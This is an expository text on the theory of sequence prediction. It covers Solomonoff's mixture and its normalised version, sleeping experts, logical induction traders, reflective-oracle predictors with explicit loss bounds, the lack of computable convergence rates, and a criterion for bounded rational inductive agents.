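The repeated-bit rule can be extended to a complete source, A, by treating every odd bit as a fair coin toss. A is computable, so M's total log loss never exceeds A's by more than a constant. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, M's forecasts for the even bits approach certainty with probability 1. If they aren't, a learner could keep its total loss low by predicting the odd bits better than A does, while still making errors on the even bits.

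A mixture of two experts can do exactly this. Expert A follows the rule above. Expert B knows every odd bit in advance but gives each even bit a probability of 0.5. Both start with a weight of 0.5. Each expert gives every pair of bits a probability of 0.5, so their weights are equal again at the end of every pair. Between the two bits, however, B has two-thirds of the weight, because it predicted the odd bit better. The mixture therefore gives the correct even bit a probability of

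1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/3.

This never improves. After every pair, the mixture has zero regret towards both experts, yet it never learns a rule that A always follows.

If no program can generate the odd bits, B isn't one of the semimeasures in M, so this example doesn't show whether M itself can fail.

### Solomonoff's mixture and its normalised version

Lattimore and colleagues prove that, on some sequence that obeys the repeated-bit rule, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. This happens because M, as a semimeasure, always leaves some probability for the sequence to end. On this sequence, that probability is above a fixed positive level just before infinitely many of the even bits.

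The proof first builds a string after which M gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending. It fixes a number n, such as 100, starts with the empty string, and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation gives one of the string's two one-bit extensions a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the proof adds the other bit to the string. Each added bit rules out more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of M's probability, so the string eventually stops growing. Each of its extensions then has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

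The string itself is far more probable, because a short program that contains the number 100 can carry out this procedure and print the string. M therefore gives it a probability of at least about 2⁻¹³, up to a constant factor, and puts almost all of that probability on the sequence ending there. Lattimore and colleagues join a series of such strings into an infinite sequence, then write every bit twice so that the result obeys the rule.

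M still gives the correct bit a higher probability than the wrong one. Its probability for the correct bit stays above some fixed positive number, while its probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible in comparison. Solomonoff's normalised version of M divides the probabilities of the two possible next bits by their sum, so its probability for the correct bit approaches 1. For example, if M gives 0.3 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, the normalised version gives 0.75 and 0.25.

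Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every deterministic rule of this kind. Let f be a program that always finishes and, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong, the normalised probability of the bits it predicts tends to 1.

The proof concerns the programs that print the bits so far and then a bit that breaks the rule. Because f always finishes, another program can check their output and halt at the first bit that differs from f's prediction. This turns every rule-breaking program into one that prints a single finite string and halts. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints exactly x and halts. If x is the bits so far followed by the wrong bit, the rule-breaking programs have a total probability of at most a constant times m(x). Correcting the last bit of x changes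 m(x) by at most a constant factor. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showed in 2010 that m(x)/M(x) tends to 0 along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share of the probability also tends to 0.

The theorem extends to a program f that may run forever on other data, provided it finishes on every prefix of the actual sequence. For example, a sequence might list programs that all print something, each followed by the first bit of its output. The normalised version learns to predict those output bits, because f can find each one by running the program. The theorem doesn't cover an f that predicts a 1 for every program that halts and gives no answer for the others, and Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for programs like this f.

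They also left two questions open. The first concerns the rate of convergence, which the theorem does not give. They asked whether the shortfall (1 minus the probability of the correct bit), summed over all of f's predictions, is at most a constant times the length of the shortest program for f. The second is whether the normalised version can learn random rules, such as "each even bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.8".

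### Experts that abstain

Prediction with expert advice can handle rules that predict only some of the data by letting experts abstain. Freund, Schapire and colleagues call such experts specialists in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. A specialist is awake when it makes a forecast and asleep otherwise. The learner takes a weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts. After the outcome, it updates only those specialists' weights, keeping their sum the same. In one application, the learner sorts news articles by topic, and each word has a specialist that is awake only when the word appears in the article.

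Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, prove that a learner can keep its regret to each of N specialists to at most (ln N)/η, counting only the rounds in which that specialist makes a prediction. This is the same bound as for experts that predict in every round, and it holds for losses such as log loss and squared loss.

One way to understand the result is to suppose that every sleeping expert gives the learner's own forecast. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth credit this idea to Chernov and Vovk in *Putting Bayes to sleep*. The learner's forecast is then an average that includes the forecast itself, and the only solution to this equation is the average of the experts that are awake. A sleeping expert has the same loss as the learner, so the learner's regret towards it doesn't change in that round. Under log loss, the usual limit of ln(1/w) on the regret towards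 an expert with prior weight w therefore applies to the rounds in which that expert is awake.

This solves the problem in the example with A and B, because A no longer loses weight on the odd bits if it sleeps on them. For the first four even bits, the mixture gives the correct value probabilities of 0.75, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94, and its total loss on the even bits never exceeds ln 2.

### A trader that bets only on even bits

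In logical induction, a trader can abstain by placing no order. Suppose the deductive process reports one recorded bit a day, as in the webcam example, and each bit becomes known the day after the learner prices it. On every even day, a trader buys 1 − p shares of the sentence "this bit equals the one before it", where p is the sentence's price. The sentence is true on every even day, so the trader gains (1 − p)² when the bet settles. The trader never risks more than a quarter of a unit, so its losses are bounded. If the price stayed below 0.9, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The same argument applies to any level below 1, so the price must tend to 1.

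If this trader is third on LIA's list, the wealth bound limits its profit from day 3 onwards to less than 24. The price is therefore 0.9 or lower on fewer than 2,400 even days from then on. This limit holds whatever other traders do, even if some predict all the odd bits correctly and bet badly on the even ones, as expert B would.

### Incomplete models

Kosoy's generalisation of LIA covers a much wider range of partial rules, which Kosoy calls incomplete models. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences. For the repeated-bit rule, the set contains every distribution in which each even-numbered bit matches the bit before it with probability 1. In one of these distributions, the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, and in another, every bit is 1.

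Kosoy's main theorem takes any countable family of incomplete models and constructs a single forecaster for all of them. With probability 1, the distance between the forecast and each model that contains the true distribution tends to 0. This holds even if an opponent chooses the true distribution and makes the data depend on the forecasts.

A specialist chooses which rounds to predict, while an incomplete model can also constrain just one aspect of an observation. In one of Kosoy's examples, a noisy sensor has three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 0.1. If a forecaster gave the first reading a probability of only 0.02, a gambler who knew nothing else about the sensor could buy shares in that reading for 0.02 each, when they are worth at least 0.1 on average.

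The proof uses gamblers that bet against forecasts outside a closed convex set of distributions. A flat boundary separates any such forecast from the set and gives a bet with positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. The forecaster dominates all the gamblers, so its forecasts can't keep falling outside the set by more than some fixed distance.

Kosoy's forecaster gives probabilities for the whole future, so it also learns about pairs that haven't started yet. For any fixed k, the probability it assigns to the two bits matching in the pair k places ahead tends to 1. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence.

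### Reflective oracles

Kusum obtains a numerical bound by applying the idea behind sleeping experts to a universal mixture. For M, the corresponding hypothesis would copy M's forecasts for the odd bits and give probability 1 to the repeated bit at each even position. If M dominated this hypothesis, M's total loss on the even bits would be bounded, so its forecasts for them would approach certainty. The counterexample from Lattimore and colleagues shows that this doesn't always happen, so the hypothesis must lie outside the class that M dominates. A program can approximate any hypothesis in that class from below, but this one depends on M's forecasts, which no program can approximate in this way.

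Kusum therefore needs a class that contains both a dominant predictor and every hypothesis that a program can compute from that predictor's forecasts. A reflective oracle provides such a class. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines the oracle as a device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T prints 1 greater than p?", where T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and always answers "no" if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

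The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T's own probability of printing 1 exceeds 0.5, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", T would never print 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", T would always print 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if each answer has probability 0.5, T prints 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

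Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every such program that finishes with probability 1. They also show that, for suitable finite sets of questions, a Nash equilibrium of a certain game gives valid answers.

Kusum uses a version that also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes with probability 0.2. The oracle then answers as if T printed 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and printed 0 otherwise. Every program therefore defines a proper probability measure, which assigns no probability to the sequence ending.

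Kusum calls the predictor ξ and explains that it comes from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The paper studies players who must predict opponents as complex as themselves, which leads to the same problem of self-reference. The predictor belongs to the class of measures that programs can compute with the oracle, and it dominates every measure in that class.

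### A hypothesis that corrects the predictor

A program with access to the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts to any required accuracy, adjust them by any computable rule, and use the results as its own forecasts. The adjusted forecasts define another measure in the class, so ξ dominates it. Like the experts that Vovk studied, this measure makes forecasts that depend on those of the predictor it competes with.

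For the repeated-bit rule, the comparison hypothesis copies ξ on the odd bits and gives probability 1 to the repeated bit. The two have the same loss on the odd bits, so ξ's regret towards the hypothesis is simply ξ's total loss on the even bits. On every sequence that obeys the rule, then,

ξ's total log loss on the even bits ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. C depends on ξ and the programming language, but not on the rule. If K + C = 100, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.5 or less at most 100 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times. The total shortfall is never greater than the total log loss, so it is also at most K + C, which is the kind of bound that Lattimore and colleagues wanted for the normalised version of M.

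Kusum's main theorem covers rules that restrict the probability of the next bit without determining the bit. After every string of past bits, the rule gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the rule has no restriction, the limits are 0 and 1. The comparison hypothesis uses ξ's forecast if it is within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. Let d be the distance between ξ's forecast and the comparison hypothesis's forecast.

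Suppose the limits are 0.4 and 0.6 and ξ's forecast is 0.9. The comparison hypothesis forecasts 0.6, so d is 0.3. If the true probability is 0.6, ξ's expected log loss is higher by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

The difference is even larger for any other true probability within the limits. In general it is at least 2d², which is 0.18 in this example. Since ξ dominates the comparison hypothesis, the total difference is bounded. For every distribution that obeys the rule,

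2 · E[Σ d²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where the sum runs over all rounds and K is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits.

If K + C = 100, the right-hand side is about 69.3, so the expected sum of d² is at most about 34.7. Every forecast that misses the limits by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most about 3,466, out of infinitely many. For misses of more than 0.05, the bound is about 13,863.

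The bound has the same form as the one for M on a complete computable source, but K is the length of a description of the rule alone, and the odd bits may have no finite description. Kusum doesn't calculate C, so 100 is only an illustration, and the true value of K + C could be much larger even for a simple rule.

The theorem also covers random rules. If each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.8, both limits are 0.8 after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0, and ξ's forecasts for the even bits converge to these values with probability 1. This answers the question about random rules for ξ, but Kusum leaves it open for the normalised version of M.

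### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum's result that ξ's average error tends to zero needs no assumption about where the data come from. The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that shifts all of ξ's forecasts slightly up or slightly down, and dominance limits how much the shift can reduce the total loss.

The argument also works for a weighted average, in which the weight of each round is a computable function of the forecast, between 0 and 1. Let W be the total weight so far, and let y be a fraction up to 1/2 that sets the size of the shift. Kusum's proof shows that the weighted average error, in either direction, is at most

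(K + C) ln 2 / (yW) + y,

where K now describes how the comparison hypothesis adjusts ξ's forecasts. As W grows, the first term disappears, and y can be as small as we like, so the average error tends to 0 whenever the total weight is infinite.

With K + C = 100 and y = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.1 once W reaches about 27,726. If every round has a weight of 1, ξ's average forecast is within 0.1 of the proportion of 1s from about round 27,726 onwards. Unlike the limit on the number of bad forecasts, this bound gives a round from which the guarantee holds, although the guarantee applies only to an average. The unbiasedness theorems for logical inductors don't give such a round.

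Calibration follows from choosing weights that pick out a range of forecasts. For example, the weights could be positive only for forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, and fall gradually to 0 at the ends of that range. If the total weight of ξ's forecasts is infinite, the weighted proportion of 1s in those rounds gets arbitrarily close to the range and stays that close.

This holds even on Putnam's diagonal sequence for ξ, in which each bit is 1 if ξ's forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If ξ gave forecasts below 0.4 infinitely often, the bit would be 1 every time, which calibration rules out. For the same reason, ξ can give only finitely many forecasts above 0.6, or outside any narrower range around 0.5. So ξ's forecasts tend to 0.5, just as a logical inductor's prices do for sentences about those same prices.

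### The cost of the explicit bounds

Kusum's predictor shares several properties with logical inductors, and it has explicit bounds that the logical induction criterion doesn't provide. But no program can compute the oracle. For any sentence φ, a program can search for proofs of φ and of its negation, printing 1 if it finds a proof of φ and 0 if it finds a proof of the negation. When asked whether the probability of a 1 is greater than 0.5, the oracle must answer "yes" if φ is a theorem and "no" if the axioms refute φ. The proof that M gives completions of arithmetic zero probability showed that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way.

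Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, but Kusum's bounds apply to ξ's exact forecasts, not to the estimates available at any given time.

The oracle also removes much of the uncertainty that logical induction was meant to handle. For example, a short program can compute the 10^100th digit of π and print 1 if it is a 7. Someone with the oracle can find out whether the digit is a 7 by asking one question about the program instead of running it.

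Kusum also constructs a dominant predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every measure in the class. It stores this information in its forecasts after certain initial strings, such as 0, 10 and 110. Its forecasts differ from ξ's at most once along any sequence, and its total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. The predictor can therefore replace the oracle in defining the class, but it is still uncomputable.

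Finally, each bit has to become known before the next forecast. Kusum partly relaxes this with a version of the main theorem for events that depend on the next m bits, where m is fixed:

2 · E[Σ d²] ≤ m (K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2.

The brackets around log₂ m mean rounding up to a whole number. With m = 2, ξ can learn that the next two bits will match before seeing either. If K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 7,001. For events that depend on the next 1,000 bits, the bound is about 3.8 million. The bound grows without limit as m does, so it gives no guarantee when the wait for outcomes keeps getting longer, as it does for the repeated coins. It also doesn't apply to sentences that the axioms never settle.

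## Why a logical inductor has no computable convergence rate

No program can compute in general the day by which a logical inductor's price for a particular sentence will be accurate. There is also no single limit on errors that covers every trader, and how much computing each day's prices will take is largely an open question.

### The day by which a price is accurate

If φ is a theorem, its price tends to 1, so for any margin ε, the price eventually stays above 1 − ε. A convergence rate for theorems is a function f that assigns a day f(φ, ε) to every sentence φ and margin ε, such that if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε on every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a function for any logical inductor over a theory that can represent computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

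Suppose that some program did compute f. A second program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel:

- It looks for a proof of φ, and answers "yes" if it finds one.
- It tries the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, looking for a day after f(φ, margin) on which the price of φ is 1 − margin or lower. It answers "no" if it finds one.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and, by the definition of f, the search for a low price never does. If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, but the Occam bounds imply that the limit of its price is below 1. For example, if the limit is 0.97, the price eventually stays below 0.98, and the search finds a day when it is below 0.98 with a margin of 1/50. The program would therefore correctly decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

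There is no computable convergence rate even for rough accuracy. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays above 0.9 if it is a theorem. Given φ, a second program could compute these days for φ and "not φ", then search for a later day on which the two prices add up to less than 1.5. Such a day exists because the sum tends to 1. The program would output "yes" if the price of φ is above 0.9 on that day and "no" otherwise. If φ is a theorem, its price is above 0.9, so the output is "yes". If the axioms refute φ, the price of "not φ" is above 0.9, so the price of φ is below 0.6 and the output is "no". The second program would therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible, as shown in the proof that M gives completions of arithmetic zero probability.

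No program can compute convergence rates for the theorem about lists either. That theorem guarantees that the price on day n of the nth theorem on an efficient list tends to 1 as n grows. A list can repeat one sentence forever, so a program that computed rates for lists would also compute them for single sentences.

For any one theorem, the safe day is a number, so some program prints it, but no single program can find it for every theorem. The same is true of a much cruder method that prices every sentence at 0.5 until the deductive process outputs it, and at 1 from then on. A computable convergence rate for this method would limit how long each theorem's proof takes to appear, and a program could decide whether φ is a theorem by waiting that long. EvOp's time bound avoids the problem by taking as given the dates on which outcomes become known.

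The proof also requires the theory to be undecidable. It does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because a program can decide whether any given sentence of that theory is a theorem.

### Changing finitely many days

A logical inductor can give absurd prices on any particular day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to 0.

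To prove this, they turn a trader that exploits the original prices into one that exploits the altered prices. The original trader may not work unchanged, because its later orders can depend on the day-23 prices. For example, it might buy φ every day in a quantity equal to φ's price on day 23. If that price changes from 0.5 to 0, it buys nothing. The new trader's program therefore stores the original day-23 prices as constants and uses them wherever the old rule refers to that day's prices.

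The new trader places the same orders as the old one. Their profits differ only because of the prices on day 23, and the difference is at most the number of shares traded that day, since no price can change by more than 1. This difference is fixed, so the new trader's possible profit is still unlimited and its possible loss is still limited. Conversely, the same construction turns a trader that exploits the altered prices into one that exploits the originals.

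The argument works for any finite number of days, so any finite run of prices, however bad, is the start of some logical inductor. It also shows that no single convergence rate, even an uncomputable one, holds for all logical inductors. For any proposed function f, take a logical inductor and set its price for "1 + 1 = 2" to 0 on the day after f("1 + 1 = 2", 0.1). The altered prices still meet the criterion, but f is not a convergence rate for them.

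### Traders with the answers built in

After any given day, some trader can still make more than a small profit because its program contains answers to hard questions.

For each day n, we can write 1,000 sentences about the logical inductor's own prices. Sentence i says that it has the lowest price of the thousand on day n, with ties going to the lower-numbered sentence. Exactly one of the thousand is true, so their prices add up to nearly 1 when n is large. The true sentence has the lowest price, so its price is at most about 0.001.

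A trader whose program contains the number of the true sentence can buy 900 shares of it for about 0.9 in total, and they will eventually be worth 900. The trader's order does not depend on prices, so it meets the continuity requirement, whereas an order to buy whichever sentence is cheapest would not. For every late enough day, there is a trader whose program contains the right number, and the same argument works with any number larger than 1,000. Therefore, there is no day after which all traders' profits stay below a common limit.

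For each list of theorems, there is a day after which the prices are close to 1, but these traders also show that no single day works for every list. An efficient program can produce a list that repeats "1 + 1 = 2" on every day except day n, when it gives the true sentence from that day's thousand. The price of that sentence on day n is about 0.001.

A limit on profit that depends on the trader is still possible, as LIA's wealth bound shows. Storing one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If each bet settles before the next, each stored answer multiplies the trader's money by about 900, which is close to 2¹⁰, or a doubling for each bit. If LIA gave each trader a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its program in bits, the limit on the trader's profit would also double with each extra bit. A limit that grew much more slowly would be too low for traders with long lists of answers.

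A limit for an individual trader can cover many patterns, because a single efficient trader can bet on many pairs of sentences and try many ways of finding proofs. Once such a trader has no worthwhile bets left, the prices are good on all of those patterns.

### The cost of each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute its prices for day n and how quickly those prices approach their limits. They leave its exact form as an open problem.

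The number of days a logical inductor takes to converge is a poor measure of its speed unless we also know how much computing it does each day. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* makes a new logical inductor from an old one by keeping only the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ). The new inductor's fifth day is the old one's day 2³², or about 4.3 billion. If a price took 4 billion days to come close to its limit before, it now takes five, but the computing is the same. The proof that a logical inductor has no computable convergence rate places no limit on the computing done each day, so it applies to the new inductor too.

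No logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. Garrabrant's proof on averages used the sentence φₙ, defined as "the price of φₙ on day n is below 1/2", whose price on day n tends to 1/2 as n grows. If a polynomial-time program could compute that price, it could also list whichever of φₙ and "not φₙ" is a theorem. The prices of the listed theorems would then have to tend to 1, which contradicts the limit of 1/2.

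LIA takes far longer than polynomial time, partly because it must search for approximate fixed points, which are hard to find in general. Admitting only traders that run in linear time would reduce the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same construction would work, though the resulting prices would lack some of the properties that polynomial-time traders enforce.

### Whether guarantees without dates are useful

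In 2017, researchers disagreed about how much the lack of a computable convergence rate matters. A critic argued that the criterion is too weak to identify good algorithms because it makes a separate guarantee about each trader but none about any given day. At any time, LIA's pool contains only finitely many traders, so nearly all the properties that the criterion guarantees have not yet affected any price.

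The critic compared this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. For x² − 2, Newton's method starts from 1 and gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, which is already very close to √2. Another method goes through all the fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best one so far. Both methods satisfy a criterion that requires only convergence, but only Newton's method is useful.

The theorem about changing finitely many days proves that the criticism of the criterion is correct, since knowing only that some prices come from a logical inductor gives no information about today's prices. The criterion may still have been worth satisfying. One reply was that anyone can see that a list of all fractions comes close to √2, whereas it took a difficult proof to show that there are computable prices no efficient trader can exploit. That reply defends the value of the existence proof, but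 it doesn't show that LIA gives good prices soon enough to matter.

Another defence was that Bayesian learning has no uniform speed either. A learner with a low prior weight on the right hypothesis may take a long time to find it, and no learner can distinguish two hypotheses until their predictions differ. The counterargument was that logical induction is worse off, because even a computable rate for each sentence is impossible. Computer scientists take a slow polynomial-time algorithm as a sign that a practical one may exist, but an exponential-time algorithm is much less encouraging if they know the problem has no polynomial-time solution. On this view, logical induction resembles the exponential-time algorithm, except that the barrier is computability instead of speed.

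Like logical inductors, ordinary Bayesian learners can lack a computable convergence rate. Suppose every outcome is 1, and a learner gives half its prior weight to expert A, which always gives 1 a probability of 1. The learner divides the other half among experts B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Expert Bₖ gives 1 a probability of 0 in round t if the kth program on a list of all programs halts after exactly t steps. In all other rounds, it agrees with A.

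The experts' forecasts and the learner's are all computable. The learner's total log loss is at most ln 2, so it can assign 1 a probability of 0.9 or less in at most six rounds. But in the round when Bₖ disagrees, the learner's forecast falls to 1 − 2^(−k−1) or lower. A program that could compute the last round with a forecast that low, for any given k, could run the kth program for that many steps and find out whether it halts. No program can do this for every k. So a Bayesian learner can have an excellent regret bound but no computable convergence rate, even on a sequence of 1s.

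The Bayesian learner can make only a limited number of bad forecasts, but the logical induction criterion sets no such limit. Another participant in the dispute proposed adding the same kind of limit to logical induction, restricting how much each trader can win but not when it wins. LIA's wealth bound already restricts each trader's winnings in this way.

A limit on the number of bad days is somewhat useful even if we don't know when they occur. In the earlier example, the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 0.6 or less on fewer than 150 days from day 3 onwards. Someone who checks the prices on a day chosen at random from the first 15,000 of those days therefore has less than a 1% chance of finding such a low sum. The limit gives no such assurance about a particular day, and for a trader far down the list it may be too large to be useful in practice.

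### Bounds that differ between hypotheses

In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) works out exactly when a learner can have a separate error limit for each hypothesis. In Lu's setting, an opponent secretly chooses a hypothesis, a function that answers every question with 0 or 1. Each round, the opponent asks a question, the learner predicts the answer, and the opponent reveals the hypothesis's answer. The learner succeeds if its total number of errors has a limit that depends on the hypothesis but not on the questions.

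The result uses the Littlestone dimension of a class of hypotheses, which is the smallest limit on errors that a learner can guarantee for the whole class. A class of 16 hypotheses has a dimension of at most 4, just as a learner can limit itself to 4 errors when one of 16 experts is perfect. An infinite class can also have a small dimension. For example, the class of functions on the real numbers that equal 1 at no more than five points has a dimension of five, because a learner that predicts 0 at each point until it has seen a 1 there makes at most five errors.

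Lu proves that separate limits are possible exactly when the hypotheses can be divided into a countable list of classes, each with a finite dimension. The learner runs the best algorithm for each class and counts the errors that each one would have made. It then follows the algorithm with the smallest sum of errors and list position. This uses structural risk minimisation, an idea from statistics that balances how well a class of models fits the data against a penalty for the class.

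Suppose the true hypothesis is in class k, which has dimension d. The algorithm for class k makes at most d errors, so its score never exceeds d + k. The learner therefore follows only the first d + k algorithms and makes at most d + k errors while following each one, so it makes at most (d + k)² errors in total. For example, if the true hypothesis is in class 7 and that class has dimension 3, the learner makes at most 100 errors.

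Conversely, suppose a learner has an error limit for every hypothesis. The hypotheses can be grouped by limit, with those that have a limit of n in the nth class. The learner makes at most n errors on the nth class, so each class has a finite dimension.

The division also matters when no hypothesis fits the answers. If the hypotheses can be divided into a countable list of such classes, Lu gives an algorithm whose regret towards a hypothesis in class n is of order √(dₙT), up to logarithmic factors, where dₙ is the dimension of that class. For any other collection, no rate better than linear in T can hold for every hypothesis, even with a different constant for each. So a hypothesis's place on the list can affect the constant in its regret bound without changing how the bound grows with T.

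This supports the view that lacking a uniform bound is not a defect in itself. The efficient traders and forecasters in logical induction form a countable list, so their number does not rule out a separate bound for each one. The logical induction criterion sets no such bounds because it requires only that a trader's profit be finite. It resembles a weaker standard that Lu calls consistency, under which the number of errors must be finite but may depend on the questions as well as the hypothesis. Lu considers that standard less informative because it gives the learner no bound on errors in advance.

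Lu's theorem allows the learner to be uncomputable, so it doesn't solve the problem of computability. Because there are only countably many computable sequences, the theorem gives a learner that makes finitely many errors on each of them, but Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no program can do this. The theorem also assumes that the answer arrives after every prediction, so it gives no limit on errors for sentences that take longer and longer to settle.

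### A criterion for choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies ideas from logical induction to an agent that chooses between options instead of setting prices. In each round the agent picks one option, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis here consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

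They call an agent a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against that hypothesis. It must follow the recommendation in infinitely many test rounds, and the total reward in those rounds must fall further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

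For example, suppose one option always pays 0.6 and another pays the value of a different distant binary digit of π each round. If a hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 0.6, the agent can reject it only finitely often, because the option always pays that amount. The agent's estimates must therefore reach at least 0.6, and its average reward must then reach at least 0.6 too. If the digits are unpredictable and average 0.5, the agent has to choose the first option nearly all the time.

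Oesterheld and colleagues don't use regret, because the value of an option may depend on the agent's own decision. Suppose option A pays 0.5, while option B would pay 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The agent's regret is 0.5 whichever option it picks, since B would have paid 1 if it picks A, and it gets nothing if it picks B. No deterministic agent can have low regret here, but a bounded rational inductive agent learns to take A almost every time.

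Randomising can reduce regret, but it can also reduce the reward. In another of their examples, the agent chooses option A with probability p. Option A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option B gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses A receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret, but it receives only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

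The two conditions concern only the limit, so they give no rates. As with logical induction, the published construction gives more than the conditions do. It holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so a hypothesis with a bad record can eventually bid again.

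A hypothesis's money never falls below zero, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. For example, hypothesis i could receive an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. After a million rounds, the allowances of all the hypotheses add up to about 24, so the agent's estimates are too high by at most 0.000024 per round on average.

For a hypothesis whose promises always hold, the construction gives a time after which the agent's estimate is never below what the hypothesis promises. Such a hypothesis never loses money by winning an auction, so once its allowances add up to 1, it can afford to bid any reward it promises. A larger allowance makes this time earlier but weakens the limit on overestimation. The table shows this for the tenth hypothesis.

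| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Rounds until hypothesis 10 can always afford its bid | Limit on average overestimate after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 1.5 × 10⁴³ | 0.00002 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about 2,570 | 0.0033 |

If the tenth hypothesis always promises 0.9 and keeps its promise, the larger allowance guarantees the agent an average reward of at least 0.89 over the first million rounds.

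The auction also takes much less computation than LIA, because the agent only has to find the highest bid, not a fixed point. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is generally unavoidable. If the agent could run within the hypotheses' own time limit, one of them could predict its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so the agent would fail the second condition if its estimates were below 1 infinitely often.

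These dates are possible because every reward arrives before the next round. An option that paid 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 otherwise would require deciding before the next round whether φ is a theorem, and no program can do that for every sentence. If the payment waited for a proof, an unprovable sentence would look the same as a theorem whose proof hadn't appeared yet.
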